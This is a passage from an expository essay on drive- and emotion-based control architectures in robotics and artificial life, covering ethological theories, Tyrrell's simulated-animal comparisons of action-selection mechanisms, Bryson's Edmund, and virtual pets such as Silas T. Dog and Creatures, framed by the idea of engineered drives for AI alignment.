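# Drive-based and emotion-based architectures in robotics and artificial life: their rise, their decline and what they imply for building drives into AI

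## Drives, emotions and artificial animals: the ideas and where they came from

A drive-based architecture is a control system for a robot, simulated animal or software character in which internal variables representing needs, such as hunger or fatigue, help determine what the agent does next. An emotion-based architecture uses variables representing states such as fear or joy, with or without variables for needs. From the mid-1980s, researchers in robotics and artificial life (the study of living processes by building them in software or hardware) built many such systems, including simulated animals, mobile robots, a robot head with facial expressions, commercial robot dogs and computer game characters. The field later shrank, though some of its ideas continued under other names.

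Interest in artificial drives has revived because of alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. Designers can seldom write down everything they intend, and a system trained on an incomplete statement of a goal may come to pursue something else. One proposed remedy is an engineered drive, a lasting disposition such as care for people that designers would build into the system, roughly as evolution built hunger and parental care into animals. Engineers have some forty years of experience with artificial drives. What did those drives do for the machines that had them, why did most researchers leave the approach, and how much of the experience carries over to AI systems far more capable than those machines?

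### What engineers meant by drive and emotion

A drive, in this literature, is an internal variable that rises or falls with the agent's needs and pushes it towards behaviour that meets them. Many designs derive it from homeostasis, the keeping of internal variables such as energy or temperature near a desired level, called the set point. The drive grows with the distance from the set point. If a robot's battery should stand at 80 per cent and stands at 30, the drive to recharge is proportional to the missing 50. Tyrrell (1993), in the doctoral thesis *Computational Mechanisms for Action Selection*, pictures an animal's needs as bars whose length shows how serious each departure from the best value is. Satiation is the weakening of a drive once its need has been met.

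Arkin's *Moving Up the Food Chain* describes a six-legged robot that his group at Georgia Tech and colleagues in Mexico City modelled on the praying mantis. The robot had three variables, for hunger, sex drive and fear, which all started at zero. Hunger and sex drive rose steadily, hunger twice as fast. A camera picked out coloured objects that stood for prey, mates and predators, and contact with prey or a mate reset the matching variable to zero. Fear jumped to a fixed high value when a predator came into view and dropped back when the predator had gone. In one run the robot stood still while a predator was in view, went to the prey once the predator had been taken away, and then ignored the prey and moved towards the mate.

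Hunger in that robot follows an internal clock, while fear depends on what the camera detects. Many engineers distinguished drives from emotions in roughly this way, though usage never settled. Arkin offers a working definition, with the caveat "this is a roboticist speaking", in which emotions are a subset of motivations that adjusts ongoing behaviour to support survival, whereas motivations in general can also set new goals. Other designers took their definition from psychological appraisal theories, in which an emotion results from judging an event against one's goals and standards.

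None of this commits an engineer to the view that a machine feels anything. Arbib and Fellous, in *Emotions*, point out that nobody has a criterion for saying that a robot has feelings, and they therefore describe emotion by its functions. They separate emotional expression, which serves communication and social coordination, from emotion that organises behaviour, under which they place the choice of actions, attention and learning. For machines it helps to split learning off as well, which leaves three uses of artificial emotion:

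- **Controlling behaviour.** Fear makes the mantis robot stop; hunger strengthens its response to prey.
- **Supplying a learning signal.** A fall in hunger, or a rise in a variable called joy, tells the agent that what it just did was worth repeating.
- **Communicating with people.** A drooping face or a whimper shows a human partner that the robot "needs" something.

The learning use belongs to reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each, and gradually shifts towards the actions that led to higher total reward over time. The designer chooses what earns the reward and leaves the behaviour to the algorithm.

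Emotions can serve any one of these uses in a machine without serving the others. A robot whose face droops on a timer communicates sadness although nothing inside it has changed, and the mantis robot's fear controls its legs without any facial expression. Evidence for one use is therefore weak evidence for another. For example, visitors may find a robot's expressions convincing even if its emotions don't help it choose well.

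### Theories borrowed from the study of animals

Action selection is the problem of choosing well between possible actions. Tyrrell introduces it with a zebra that is short of food and water and can see a predator nearby. It could graze, walk to the water hole or stand still to avoid being noticed, but it can do only one of these at a time. Psychology and ethology, the study of animal behaviour, had several accounts of how animals settle such conflicts, and engineers borrowed from three in particular.

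Clark Hull, an American psychologist, gave the most mathematical account of drives in the 1940s. A bodily deficit produces a drive, and in the simplest form of the theory the tendency to make a given response is *E* = *D* × *H*, where *D* is the strength of the drive and *H* the strength of the habit linking the situation to the response. Because the two multiply, a well-trained rat that has just eaten does not run the maze, and a starving rat that has learned nothing has no particular response for its hunger to strengthen. Hull added that a response gains habit strength when a reduction of drive follows it, so drive affects both current behaviour and learning. His account of learning met difficulties early, because rats that explored a maze without any reward had still learned their way around it.

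Konrad Lorenz, an Austrian ethologist, pictured each instinctive act as having its own reservoir. Liquid constantly trickles in and presses on a valve at the bottom, and an outside stimulus pulls on the same valve like a weight on a string. When the valve opens, the animal performs the act and the reservoir drains. The fuller the reservoir, the weaker the stimulus needed to open the valve. If the pressure climbs high enough, the valve opens with no stimulus at all, and an animal may, for example, go through the motions of hunting when there is no prey.

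In Lorenz's model, performing the act brings relief whatever it achieves, whereas in any homeostatic account hunger falls when energy returns to its set point. The mantis robot works like Lorenz's model in this respect, since its hunger vanishes on contact with an orange object even though its battery is no fuller. Tying satiation to the act makes a machine simpler, but it also means the drive can be satisfied while the need remains.

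Niko Tinbergen, a Dutch ethologist, arranged instincts in a hierarchy. In a male stickleback in spring, a general reproductive instinct feeds narrower ones for fighting, nest-building, courtship and care of the eggs. Each narrower instinct stays blocked until its trigger appears, then activates particular movements. The red belly of a rival, for example, triggers fighting movements such as biting or chasing. The scheme appealed to programmers, who were used to routines that call subroutines. However, the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks (1991) reports in *Intelligence Without Reason* that ethologists had largely replaced it with theories in which motivations compete, after experiments ruled out the early hierarchical models.

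Ethologists also distinguished appetitive behaviour, the flexible search for a goal such as food, from consummatory behaviour, the more fixed act that completes the search, such as eating. This distinction gives engineers a practical reason to want drives. Eating can be a reflex triggered by the food, but searching has to start and continue while no food is in sight, so something inside the agent must keep it going.

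It remained unclear how far any of these theories was true. As Tyrrell observes, too little was known about the relevant parts of animal brains to check the theories against physiology, and nobody had a satisfactory way to run them as working mechanisms and see what they produced. Tyrrell's thesis tested the drive model and Lorenz's reservoir model this way in simulation.

### Tortoises, the homeostat and Simon's interrupts

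A few people had built or imagined such creatures earlier. In 1939 the psychologist Edward Tolman described a "schematic sowbug", an imaginary woodlouse with light sensors whose hunger increased its readiness to turn and move towards food. Arkin considers it the first description of a behaviour-based robot, half a century before engineers built any under that name. In the late 1940s the neurophysiologist William Grey Walter built wheeled "tortoises" in Bristol, each with a light sensor, a touch contact and two vacuum tubes to control it. They approached moderate light and turned away from strong light, but when their batteries ran low they stopped avoiding strong light and could enter a brightly lit hutch to recharge. In effect, Walter built the need to recharge into the tortoises' response to light, rather than giving them a separate hunger variable.

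The homeostat, which the British psychiatrist Ross Ashby built in the same years, did have something like set points. Its four electrical units disturbed one another, and each had a needle that was supposed to stay near the middle of its range. When a needle strayed too far, a switch kept changing that unit's connections at random until the whole system settled. Ashby had shown how a machine could return itself to equilibrium, but the homeostat had no body and could not move around. Brooks argues that this early work stalled because vacuum tubes were too bulky for small self-contained robots, and because its builders had no way of describing behaviour in parts and so could not assemble a complicated creature from simple components.

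Emotion entered computer science by a different route. In 1963 the psychologist Ulric Neisser objected that programs meant to model human thought had no emotions and served one motive at a time. Herbert Simon replied in *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (1967) that the mind is largely a serial processor, able to attend to only a few things at once, but serves a body with many needs. He argued that these needs could queue, each waiting until the previous goal had been achieved, achieved well enough, or abandoned out of impatience or discouragement. Queuing works if meeting all the needs takes a small share of the available time and each need arises early enough. Hunger, for example, has to begin well before the body's stores run out, to allow for the time it usually takes to find food.

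Some events need a response before the current program finishes, so Simon added an interrupt system. While the main program runs, another process monitors more or less continuously for such events and can set the program aside. Sudden noises, bodily needs and anxious memories can all trigger it. In Simon's rule for bodily needs, which many later robots used in some form, each drive rises with the hours of deprivation, and faster where the body's store is smaller. At a threshold the drive becomes urgent and interrupts the current activity. He identified this interruption with much of what people call emotion. The theory also explains why emotion fades with practice. A novice cyclist keeps breaking off a conversation to attend to the road, but with practice can do both with few interruptions and little agitation.

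Simon's theory was about people, and he did not build an emotional machine. His argument is strongest for fear and alarm, and he conceded that it probably leaves out intense aesthetic emotion, such as a listener's response to music. It shows that an agent with several needs, limited attention and deadlines requires some way to interrupt one activity and attend to another. Any ordinary computer also interrupts one program to run another, and nobody calls that an emotion, so the argument does not establish that such a mechanism is enough for emotion. Oatley and Johnson-Laird (1987) placed the idea in a family of "conflict theories", which hold that emotions arise when goals are interrupted or clash, and developed their own version.

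### Robots without plans

Most robot builders of the time worked on other problems. Shakey, a wheeled robot that SRI in California developed in the late 1960s, set the pattern that Brooks calls sense-model-plan-act. It used sensor data to build an internal model of the room, planned a sequence of steps in that model, and then carried them out. Shakey and its successors relied on large external computers and specially arranged rooms, and were still very slow. The Stanford Cart failed outdoors because shadows shifted as the sun moved, which caused errors in its estimate of its own position. In the early 1980s, the first teams to attempt a self-driving vehicle for the US military tried to model the road ahead in three dimensions, but their models were wildly inaccurate. The teams that succeeded dropped the model and steered to keep the road in the correct part of the camera image.

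From about 1984 Brooks drew a general lesson from such failures. *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (Brooks, 1990) describes his subsumption architecture, in which the designer builds a robot in layers, each of which connects sensors to motors and produces a complete behaviour. The layers are made of simple state machines with timers, which send small numbers to each other along wires. A new layer can take control by blocking or replacing messages on existing wires, and otherwise the old layers run unchanged. The first robot, Allen, had a bottom layer that treated every sonar echo as a repelling force and moved the robot in the direction of the combined force. A second layer chose a random heading about every ten seconds, and a third picked out distant places and headed for them. Building robots this way, from many simple sensing-and-acting modules without a central planner, became known as behaviour-based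 robotics.

Allen and most of the early robots like it had no explicit drives. Brooks writes of a "desire" to head in a random direction, but a timer produced it, and it neither grew with deprivation nor faded with satisfaction. Herbert, a later robot, roamed offices and took empty drink cans from people's desks. Its programmer allowed it no memory longer than three seconds, and its cue to go home was that its fingers were apart with a can between them. Brooks objected on principle to representing goals explicitly inside the machine, and he had a low opinion of the existing psychology. In *Challenges for Complete Creature Architectures*, he remarks that "theories of drive have come and gone" without a definitive answer as to why an animal does one thing when several would be appropriate.

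Yet the same paper lists, among the unsolved problems, getting a robot to recharge when its batteries are low and not when they are full. His early robots settled conflicts by almost fixed priorities, but fixed priorities cannot make food matter more the longer an animal has gone without it. Brooks and his student Paul Viola had already tried to solve this problem by copying a model of hormones in lobsters, in which a substance released in response to sensory input strengthens some behaviours and weakens others. They reproduced seven of the model's eight properties in a robot. Brooks admitted that he did not know how well any of these schemes would scale, or how to predict the conflicts that would arise as designers added behaviours.

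Pattie Maes, in *Modeling Adaptive Autonomous Agents*, dates the wider movement to 1985 and explains why motives became hard to avoid. In older AI, a human operator posed one problem at a time. An autonomous agent has no operator, so it must decide for itself which problem to work on next, often with conflicting goals and little time.

### The animat and the Paris conference

The American researcher Stewart Wilson coined the word "animat" for an artificial animal in *Knowledge Growth in an Artificial Animal* (Wilson, 1986). He argued that the essence of intelligence lies in surviving in a real environment, so researchers could learn something about intelligence from even a simple simulated animal, provided that its problems resembled a real animal's. Wilson wanted the animat to start with as little built-in knowledge as possible and learn the rest. He did build in a set of special signals,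 such as those that come with eating or pain, and the animat acted to get the best rate of these signals it could.

Wilson's scheme has the agent maximise a signal, whereas Ashby's has it keep a variable near a set point, a difference that recurs throughout the subject. Maes accepts both a reward to maximise and internal needs to keep within "viability zones" as ways to give an agent goals. An agent with a set point stops when it gets there, but one that maximises a signal never has enough of it unless the designer adds satiation.

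The two traditions met in Paris on 24–28 September 1990, at the first conference on the Simulation of Adaptive Behavior. The organisers wanted to find out whether people who study animals and people who build robots could learn from each other. In the proceedings, *From Animals to Animats*, Meyer and Wilson judged that they could, and that a new field was emerging. The volume contains 62 papers, most of them chosen from more than 90 submissions. Brooks sat on the programme committee alongside the ethologist David McFarland and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning.

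Drives were one of many topics at the conference, and only four papers appear under "Motivation and Emotion": a synthesis of ethological and psychological models of motivation, an argument that animals use pleasure to settle conflicts between motives, a design for machine motivation, and Jürgen Schmidhuber's proposal for artificial curiosity and boredom. The next session, on action selection, included a paper by Toby Tyrrell and John Mayhew on a simulated environment for comparing rival theories of motivation on the same task.

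## A simulated animal that must eat, hide and mate: testing ways to choose between drives

For his thesis, Tyrrell ran his tests in the simulated environment that he and Mayhew had presented in Paris. He gave five mechanisms control of the same simulated animal, with the same senses and available actions, and counted how often it mated before it died. Such controlled comparisons were rare in the field.

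### The animal and its world

The world is a grid of 25 by 25 squares, which the program fills at random for every run. It contains food, water, shade, thick cover, dangerous places such as cliffs and bogs, and a den near the centre. Prey, potential mates and two kinds of predator move across it, along with other animals that do not hunt but can injure anything in their way. A day lasts 500 time steps, and the animal lives for at most ten days.

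At each step the animal performs one of 35 actions, such as drinking, cleaning itself, freezing, courting or moving in one of eight directions. It has six internal variables: fat, carbohydrate, protein, water, temperature and cleanliness. Shortages and injuries reduce its health, and it dies when its health reaches zero. Tyrrell lists 13 problems that compete for its time, which he deliberately made different in kind. Hunger has a set point and grows slowly. A predator matters only when it is near, but then it matters immediately. A cliff has no set point and requires no particular action, as long as the animal doesn't step towards it.

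The animal perceives its surroundings badly. It sees about three squares away in daylight and nothing beyond its own square at night, when predators see as well as they do by day. Within that range, vegetation and distance lower the chance of seeing correctly. In one of Tyrrell's examples the chance is 26 per cent, even though the animal is looking straight at the square. When perception fails, the animal may miss a real predator or run from one that isn't there. Its estimate of its own position also becomes less accurate as it walks, until it recognises a familiar feature. About one action in a hundred goes wrong.

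The score is the number of times the animal mates in its lifetime, and survival itself doesn't count. Natural selection favours animals that pass on their genes, and this one has no relatives to help, so it can do that only by reproducing. It has to reach a receptive female, court her and mate, which takes time away from its other needs. Tyrrell estimated that food required about 10 per cent of the animal's time, water 15, sleeping in the den 33 and avoiding predators 30. With its other non-mating needs included, the total came to 109 per cent, before adding the 14 per cent or so that was best spent on mating. The animal therefore has to neglect something unless it can find actions that serve two needs at once.

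Chance strongly affected how often the animal mated in a single run. With one mechanism in the standard world, the average was 6.44 matings and the standard deviation was 6.42, so a good mechanism could easily score zero on one run. Tyrrell calculated that he needed about 1,500 runs to be 95 per cent sure that an average was within 5 per cent of the true value. He ran each mechanism about 1,650 times in each of four worlds, or about 6,600 runs in all. The three extra worlds altered the animal's perception, its navigation, how reliably its actions worked and how much they drained it, to check that no mechanism won merely because it suited one set of assumptions.

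### Letting the strongest drive decide

The simplest mechanism calculates a drive between 0 and 1 for each problem and selects the problem with the highest drive. Hand-written rules then choose an action for that problem alone. If thirst is highest, for example, the animal drinks if there is water in its square. Otherwise it walks to water it can see or remember, and if it knows of none, it explores.

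In the first version the drive for water was 0.95 times the water deficit. The animal then walked straight across good water whenever some other need was slightly stronger. It also dithered. An animal halfway between food and water, and equally short of both, would eat a little, become thirstier than it was hungry, walk to the water, drink a little and walk back. Tyrrell therefore added the strength of the outside stimulus, meaning how good and how near the best known water was:

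drive = 0.95 × (deficit + deficit × stimulus)

With a deficit of 0.5 and no known water, the drive is 0.475. If the animal comes close to water and the stimulus rises to 0.8, the drive rises to 0.855, so the animal tends to stay until it has drunk enough. Both terms are necessary. Just adding deficit and stimulus would make an animal that had drunk its fill still want to drink at every pond. Only multiplying them would leave an animal dying of thirst with no drive to look for water until it saw some.

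The limits on each drive's strength gave emergencies priority. A nearby predator produced a drive of 0.99 and a cliff in the next square produced one of 0.98, while thirst could never exceed 0.95. With these settings the animal averaged 6.23 matings over the four worlds. The ethologist David McFarland had suggested that low-priority activities like grooming might never win when drives compete this way. They did win in this simulation, because Tyrrell adjusted the formulas until each activity won about as often as he thought it should.

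Lorenz's reservoirs, which fill with time and drain when the animal performs the matching behaviour, did much worse, averaging 2.71. In Tyrrell's first version, the mating reservoir grew so full when no mates were nearby that it overrode the need to escape from predators. A single mouthful emptied the food reservoir, so the animal ate once and wandered off. Tyrrell then capped the reservoirs, let each mouthful drain only part of the food reservoir, and stopped the levels from rising overnight.

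One fault remained, and it came from Lorenz's theory itself. In his model the size of the deficit sets how fast the drive grows, whereas in the drive mechanism it sets how strong the drive is. Tyrrell's food reservoir rose by 2.2 times the deficit at each step, so an animal with a steady deficit of 0.4 would add about 9 units in 10 steps and 88 units in 100 steps. Its drive would be ten times as strong after 100 steps as after 10, although its need had not changed. Tyrrell could not find settings that kept reservoirs and needs in line, partly because the animal found food more easily as it came to know its surroundings. Yet this animal's behaviour looked more single-minded and purposeful than any other's, so anyone who judged the mechanisms by watching them might have ranked it far too high.

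The third mechanism was a rigid hierarchy in the tradition of Tinbergen. It first selects a general activity such as getting food, then an option within it, such as approaching food that the animal can see, and finally a movement. At each level, only the winner passes activation down to the next. Tinbergen's account was too vague to program, so Tyrrell built a generic version that took its top-level values from the drive mechanism. It averaged 6.11 matings, and given the spread of the results, the difference from the plain drives' 6.23 could easily be chance. Both mechanisms select one need before they evaluate individual actions.

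### Why Maes's network failed

Pattie Maes had designed a network without levels, in which sequences of behaviour were supposed to emerge from activation spreading between nodes. Each node is a behaviour such as "eat fruit" or "approach food". It has lists of the preconditions that must be true before it can run, the conditions it tends to make true, and those it tends to make false. Sensors send activation to the nodes whose preconditions currently hold. Motivations send it to the nodes that satisfy them directly, so hunger activates eating.

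If no food is within reach, "eat fruit" cannot run, so it passes activation back to "approach food", which could bring food within reach. If no food is in sight either, "approach food" passes activation back to "explore". Other links pass activation forwards to behaviours that would become possible next, or suppress behaviours that would undo something useful. A behaviour runs once its conditions hold and its activation exceeds a threshold. If none qualifies, the threshold falls by a tenth and activation spreads again.

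The network averaged 0.25 matings per lifetime. Tyrrell traced this result to two design faults, both involving how activation travels.

When several nodes send activation to the same node, the network needs a rule for combining it. "Approach food" receives activation from three eating nodes, one each for cereal, fruit and prey, but all three pass on the same hunger. If each sends 0.6, the combined value should still be 0.6, and adding the inputs to get 1.8 counts the hunger three times. "Explore" may receive 0.6 each from eating, drinking and mating. These are separate needs, so their inputs should be added, and dividing the total by three would undervalue exploring. Because the activation doesn't identify the need it came from, no single rule can be right for both nodes.

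The other fault is a feedback loop. Suppose the animal is equally hungry and thirsty, with food in its own square and water a few squares away. It should eat, which brings an immediate and certain benefit. But because "drink" cannot run yet, "drink" and "approach water" pass activation back and forth and strengthen each other, while "eat", which can already run, collects only its own activation. In a simplified case with two identical needs, Tyrrell showed that the approaching node overtakes the eating node within five rounds, whatever values the designer gives the network's global settings. In the simulation, the animal repeatedly set off towards something else when it could have eaten or drunk on the spot. The network's sensors made this worse because they gave only yes or no, so a nearly empty water source looked the same as a full one.

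Tyrrell tried removing the division of activation among receiving nodes, then the division by the number of inputs from motivations, and finally used the average of the divided and undivided values. None of these repairs helped much. He stopped when the only repairs left would have replaced Maes's central idea, that a motivation reaches preparatory behaviour only through the behaviour that satisfies it. Randall Beer's simulated cockroach already offered an alternative, in which a shortage of food directly excited both feeding and the search for food. This avoids the problem of combining second-hand activation. Maes had reported that her network worked well on planning problems. The result is therefore strong evidence against one way of connecting drives to actions in an animal with many needs, but much weaker evidence against networks in general and no evidence against giving the animal drives.

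### Letting every drive vote

The most successful of the five mechanisms was developed from a robot controller that the roboticists Rosenblatt and Payton had published in 1989. In their network, every need adds to or subtracts from the value of particular actions, and the actions compete only at the end. Tyrrell compares this to a prime minister who hears what every department thinks of every option. Under winner-take-all, the prime minister would decide which department had the most urgent problem and then do whatever suited that department.

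In a simple example, an animal is both hungry and thirsty. A rich patch of food lies to the west, a large pool to the north, and a smaller patch of food beside a smaller pool to the east. The table gives invented numbers for the value of each direction to each drive.

| | West | North | East |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunger | 0.8 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Thirst | 0 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Total | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.2 |

Under winner-take-all, the strongest drive, hunger, determines the action, so the animal goes west and remains thirsty. When the two drives' values for each direction are added, east scores highest, although it is neither drive's first choice. East is a compromise action, and a mechanism that discards thirst at the first step cannot find it.

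Voting also handles dangers better. Tyrrell describes an animal with a hazard to the north and food to the west. If avoiding the hazard wins outright, the animal moves south, directly away from it. In the voting network, the hazard counts only against going north, so the animal can still go west and eat.

However, the unmodified network, which simply added the votes, scored zero in the simulation because so many needs gave the animal a reason to move that moving nearly always beat eating, drinking or mating. Tyrrell reduced the votes for preparatory actions according to how long the benefit would take to arrive and how likely the animal was to be interrupted first. He also replaced the sum with a compromise between the sum of the votes and the largest single vote. If the rule in the example above were exactly halfway between the two, east would narrowly win, with 0.9 to west's 0.8, but a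 rule closer to the largest vote could choose west.

The second change was necessary because votes can overlap. Food the animal sees, food it remembers and the general value of exploring may all favour going west, yet one meal would satisfy the hunger behind all three. The same ambiguity damaged Maes's network, but it did less harm here because hunger also reached the eating actions directly. Tyrrell admitted that his rule for combining votes was "something of a fudge".

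The table shows the average number of matings for all five mechanisms.

| Mechanism | Standard world | Altered perception | Altered navigation | Altered actions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain drives | 6.44 | 3.29 | 6.41 | 8.78 | 6.23 |
| Lorenz's reservoirs | 2.39 | 1.40 | 2.48 | 4.58 | 2.71 |
| Rigid hierarchy | 6.69 | 3.48 | 6.48 | 7.79 | 6.11 |
| Maes's network | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.25 |
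| Extended voting network | 8.09 | 3.61 | 8.16 | 13.38 | 8.31 |

The voting network came first in every world, but its lead varied a good deal. About half of its advantage over plain drives comes from the world with altered actions. Without that world, the averages would be 6.62 for voting and 5.38 for plain drives. Where perception was altered, the three better mechanisms all scored between 3.29 and 3.61. An animal that often misjudges its surroundings probably gains little from weighing its options more finely.

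Comparing the voting network with the rigid hierarchy comes closest to testing voting itself, because the hierarchy used the same lower-level connections, weights and penalties but did not combine votes. Its lower score suggests that combining votes added roughly two matings per lifetime. The comparison is still imperfect, because Tyrrell had tuned the shared weights for voting and the two mechanisms calculated their top-level values differently.

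### Bryson's list of priorities

The voting network influenced later designers, among them Bruce Blumberg, who built a virtual dog. A few years later Joanna Bryson, in *Hierarchy and Sequence vs. Full Parallelism in Action Selection*, questioned whether an animal needed to consider everything at once. She confirmed that Tyrrell's original code for the voting network reproduced his results, then compared it with her own architecture, Edmund, in control of the same animal.

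Edmund works from a list of priorities, and at every step it runs only the highest item whose trigger is satisfied. In the finished animal, escaping from predators came first, followed by pursuing mates, going home in the evening, looking around for danger, using food and water, and sleeping. An item such as mating contains its own short list. The animal mates if a courted female is in the same square, courts if a receptive one is there, and otherwise goes after one. After going home or looking around has run, it stays off for at least five steps so that lower items can run.

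Bryson started with an animal that only pursued mates. On average it lived for less than half a day, yet it mated slightly more than twice, about as often as Tyrrell's Lorenz animal and far more often than Tyrrell's version of Maes's. She gradually added other behaviours and kept those that improved the score. She then watched individual lives on the screen and corrected what went wrong. For example, cat-like predators kept killing the animal because it froze in front of them, so she stopped it from freezing when one was near. It also strayed too far to find its den at nightfall, so she added a rule that sent it towards home whenever it was getting lost.

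The final version beat the voting network in three of the four worlds. Bryson also ran both mechanisms in copies of those worlds with much less food, for example 5 to 35 fruit sources instead of 50 to 81.

| World | Edmund | Voting network | Edmund, sparse food | Voting network, sparse food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 9.12 | 8.09 | 8.17 | 4.77 |
| Altered perception | 4.02 | 3.61 | 3.56 | 2.46 |
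| Altered navigation | 9.67 | 8.16 | 10.79 | 4.56 |
| Altered actions | 11.23 | 13.38 | 10.74 | 12.53 |

With normal food, Edmund averaged 8.51 over the four worlds and the voting network 8.31. That difference was not statistically significant, although the differences within each world were. The gap was much wider when food was scarce. In the standard world, scarcity reduced Edmund's matings by about a tenth and the voting network's by about two fifths. The world with altered actions was the exception at both food levels. Bryson found from the code that activities such as mating and running used much less energy in that world, and she judged that the voting network was particularly well adapted to it.

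The table shows that, in the world with altered navigation, Edmund did better when food was scarce than when it was plentiful. This is odd, because a well-balanced animal should not benefit from losing most of its food. Edmund may have spent too much time eating when food was easy to find, a fault that Bryson had already suspected in the world with altered actions. If so, even the better animal was some way from the best balance between its needs.

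Edmund's success casts some doubt on the idea that an animal needs drives that vary continuously in strength. Its priorities are almost fixed, and a need for food serves mainly as a trigger, so the animal eats when something it needs is available and nothing higher on the list applies. As with the fixed priorities in Brooks's robots, long deprivation cannot move food up the list. This weakness mattered little in the simulated world, even when food was scarce. Lives were short, the score counted only matings, and chances to mate came and went, so putting mating above eating was usually correct. An animal that had to survive for years between breeding seasons would be a harder test for such a list.

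### The work of setting the weights

Bryson argued that the main advantage of her scheme, Edmund, was that a person could get it right. The voting network had 264 weights, of which 189 were 1 or −1 and the other 75 took 37 different values. Edmund had 26 thresholds, and all but six took one of four standard values. She spent about six days programming, spread over three weeks. For the six thresholds that mattered most, she tried random values in 4,400 trials, retested the few best sets 800 times each, and kept the best one, which raised the average score by 25 per cent.

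Tyrrell had hoped to automate this work with genetic algorithms, which breed better settings from the most successful of many random ones, but they failed despite a lot of time and computing power. Chance affected each life so much that a few unlucky runs could eliminate a good set of weights. Some mechanisms had several hundred numbers to set, and the right value for each depended on the others. If a designer doubles ten of the drives, the rest must also double to keep the behaviour the same, since only their relative strengths affect what the animal does. A drive that is sensible on its own can therefore spoil the whole animal's behaviour when added to the others. Tyrrell eventually set the weights by hand, spending about the same amount of time on each mechanism. Later researchers tried to avoid the problem by having agents learn from rewards.

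The scores are hard to interpret because they measure the mechanism and its tuning together. Bryson had a fixed target to beat and continued adjusting her animal after seeing how it did in the test worlds, while the voting network kept the weights Tyrrell had given it years before. The network was also at a disadvantage in the sparse worlds because Tyrrell had tuned it for plentiful food. New weights might have recovered some of the loss, but an animal that needs new weights whenever food becomes scarce has a real weakness.

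Tyrrell wrote the simulation before reading most of the literature on the mechanisms, so as not to favour any of them. Even so, he treated its results as warnings rather than proof, and compared the simulation to a canary in a coal mine. He trusted a low score only when he could trace it to a cause that would also operate elsewhere. By that standard, the faults in Lorenz's and Maes's designs are his most secure findings, because the reasoning behind them does not depend on the details of his grid. The exact ranking of the better mechanisms is much less secure, as Bryson's results confirmed.

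His own judgement also affected the comparison, and more runs could not have corrected for that. He allowed himself to make small improvements to each mechanism but not to change its basic nature, and he had to decide which changes went too far. The voting network went from zero to first place with the help of penalties and a combining rule that he designed himself, but he ruled out comparable changes to Maes's network as too radical, and Maes might have disagreed. The animal also had no social life apart from mating, and none of the mechanisms could learn which actions worked, so the results do not show how drives would work in an agent that learns or has to live with others.

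## Virtual animals for the public: Silas the dog, Creatures and The Sims

Unlike Tyrrell's animal, which only had to reproduce, a virtual pet has to seem alive to its owner, so it must respond to people and, ideally, learn from them. In the 1990s several designers used drives for this purpose, and some of their animals ran on home computers.

### Silas T. Dog

In the mid-1990s, Bruce Blumberg built Silas T. Dog, an animated dog in a three-dimensional virtual world, at the MIT Media Lab. A visitor stood in front of a large screen while a camera filmed them, and the computer placed their image beside the dog in the virtual world. Without wearing any equipment, visitors could make Silas sit with a gesture, have him fetch a virtual ball, or walk around and let him follow.

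Each of Silas's behaviours had a strength, and the strongest in a group of rivals took control. In outline, Blumberg's rule was:

strength = interest × (drive combined with stimulus) − inhibition from rival behaviours

The stimulus is what ethologists call a releaser, an outside cue such as the sight of food. Blumberg let the designer add drive and stimulus or multiply them, depending on the behaviour. The interest term represents fatigue. Interest falls while a behaviour runs and recovers afterwards, so a dog that cannot reach a ball eventually gives up and does something else. Satiation could not make the dog stop trying, because it never gets the ball. Behaviours that lost the competition for control could still influence how Silas moved, for example by altering his gait. This idea is related to the voting network in Tyrrell's tests.

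Blumberg later made Silas able to learn, using changes in the dog's drives as the reward. The design influenced the robot head Kismet. But Silas ran on laboratory equipment, and few people ever interacted with it.

### Creatures and its chemical drives

Creatures, a computer game by the self-taught British programmer Steve Grand, brought a more ambitious design to ordinary home computers. Maxis, the American company that later made The Sims, had published one of Grand's earlier games and wanted to work with him again. Grand writes in *About me* that the idea he suggested to them eventually became Creatures. The game went on sale in Europe in late 1996 and in America and Japan in mid-1997, according to *The Creatures Global Digital Ecosystem* (1999).

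In Creatures, the player hatches small furry animals called norns and raises them in a world of plants, toys, lifts and hostile creatures called grendels. The player uses an on-screen hand to stroke a norn as a reward or slap it as a punishment, and can also teach norns simple words and breed them.

*Creatures* (Grand, Cliff and Malhotra, 1996), a technical report finished shortly before the game's launch, describes a norn's body as containing simulated chemicals, each of which is just an identifying number and a concentration. Some of these chemicals represent drives, and a higher concentration means a more pressing drive. *The AI of Creatures* (Zucconi, 2020) lists 13 drives, including hunger, pain, tiredness, loneliness, overcrowding, fear, boredom and anger. Heat and cold are separate drives, so the temperature is comfortable when both are low.

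Events in the world release other chemicals that raise or lower the drives. Two kinds of reaction then turn a change in a drive into a signal for learning:

drive raiser → drive + punishment

drive reducer + drive → reward

The second reaction can happen only if some of the drive is already present. Suppose a meal releases 60 units of hunger reducer, and one unit of reducer combines with one unit of hunger to make one unit of reward. A norn with 100 units of hunger gets 60 units of reward, a norn with 5 gets 5, and one that has just eaten its fill gets none. Because the reward shrinks as hunger falls, the designers did not need a separate rule to stop norns from learning to eat all the time.

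Different norns can learn different lessons from the same object. A shower reduces heat, cold and tiredness but increases sleepiness. A hot, tired norn gets more reward than punishment from it. If a norn is already comfortable, the reducers have nothing to react with, so it gets only the punishment for becoming sleepier.

### How a hungry norn learns to eat

A norn's brain has about 1,000 artificial neurons in nine groups, or "lobes", with some 5,000 connections. Zucconi gives the exact number in the first generation as 952. With ten norns in the world, a home computer of 1996 had to process about 20,000 neurons and 100,000 connections every second, or two updates a second for each brain, while also drawing the game.

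Suppose a norn is hungry and standing beside food. One lobe fixes the norn's attention on a single object, here the food. Signals for "hungry", "looking at food" and "it is near me" then reach the largest lobe, which has 640 cells. Each of these cells receives one to four signals and fires only when all of them are active. A cell that happens to connect to these three signals therefore fires when the norn is hungry and looking at nearby food.

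These cells feed a decision lobe of 16 cells, one for each possible action. Each decision cell adds up the signals from connections that encourage its action, subtracts the signals from those that discourage it, and keeps part of its previous total. The norn performs the action with the highest value. Norns eat food by pushing it, so if "push" wins, the norn eats. The food releases hunger reducer, which reacts with the hunger to make reward.

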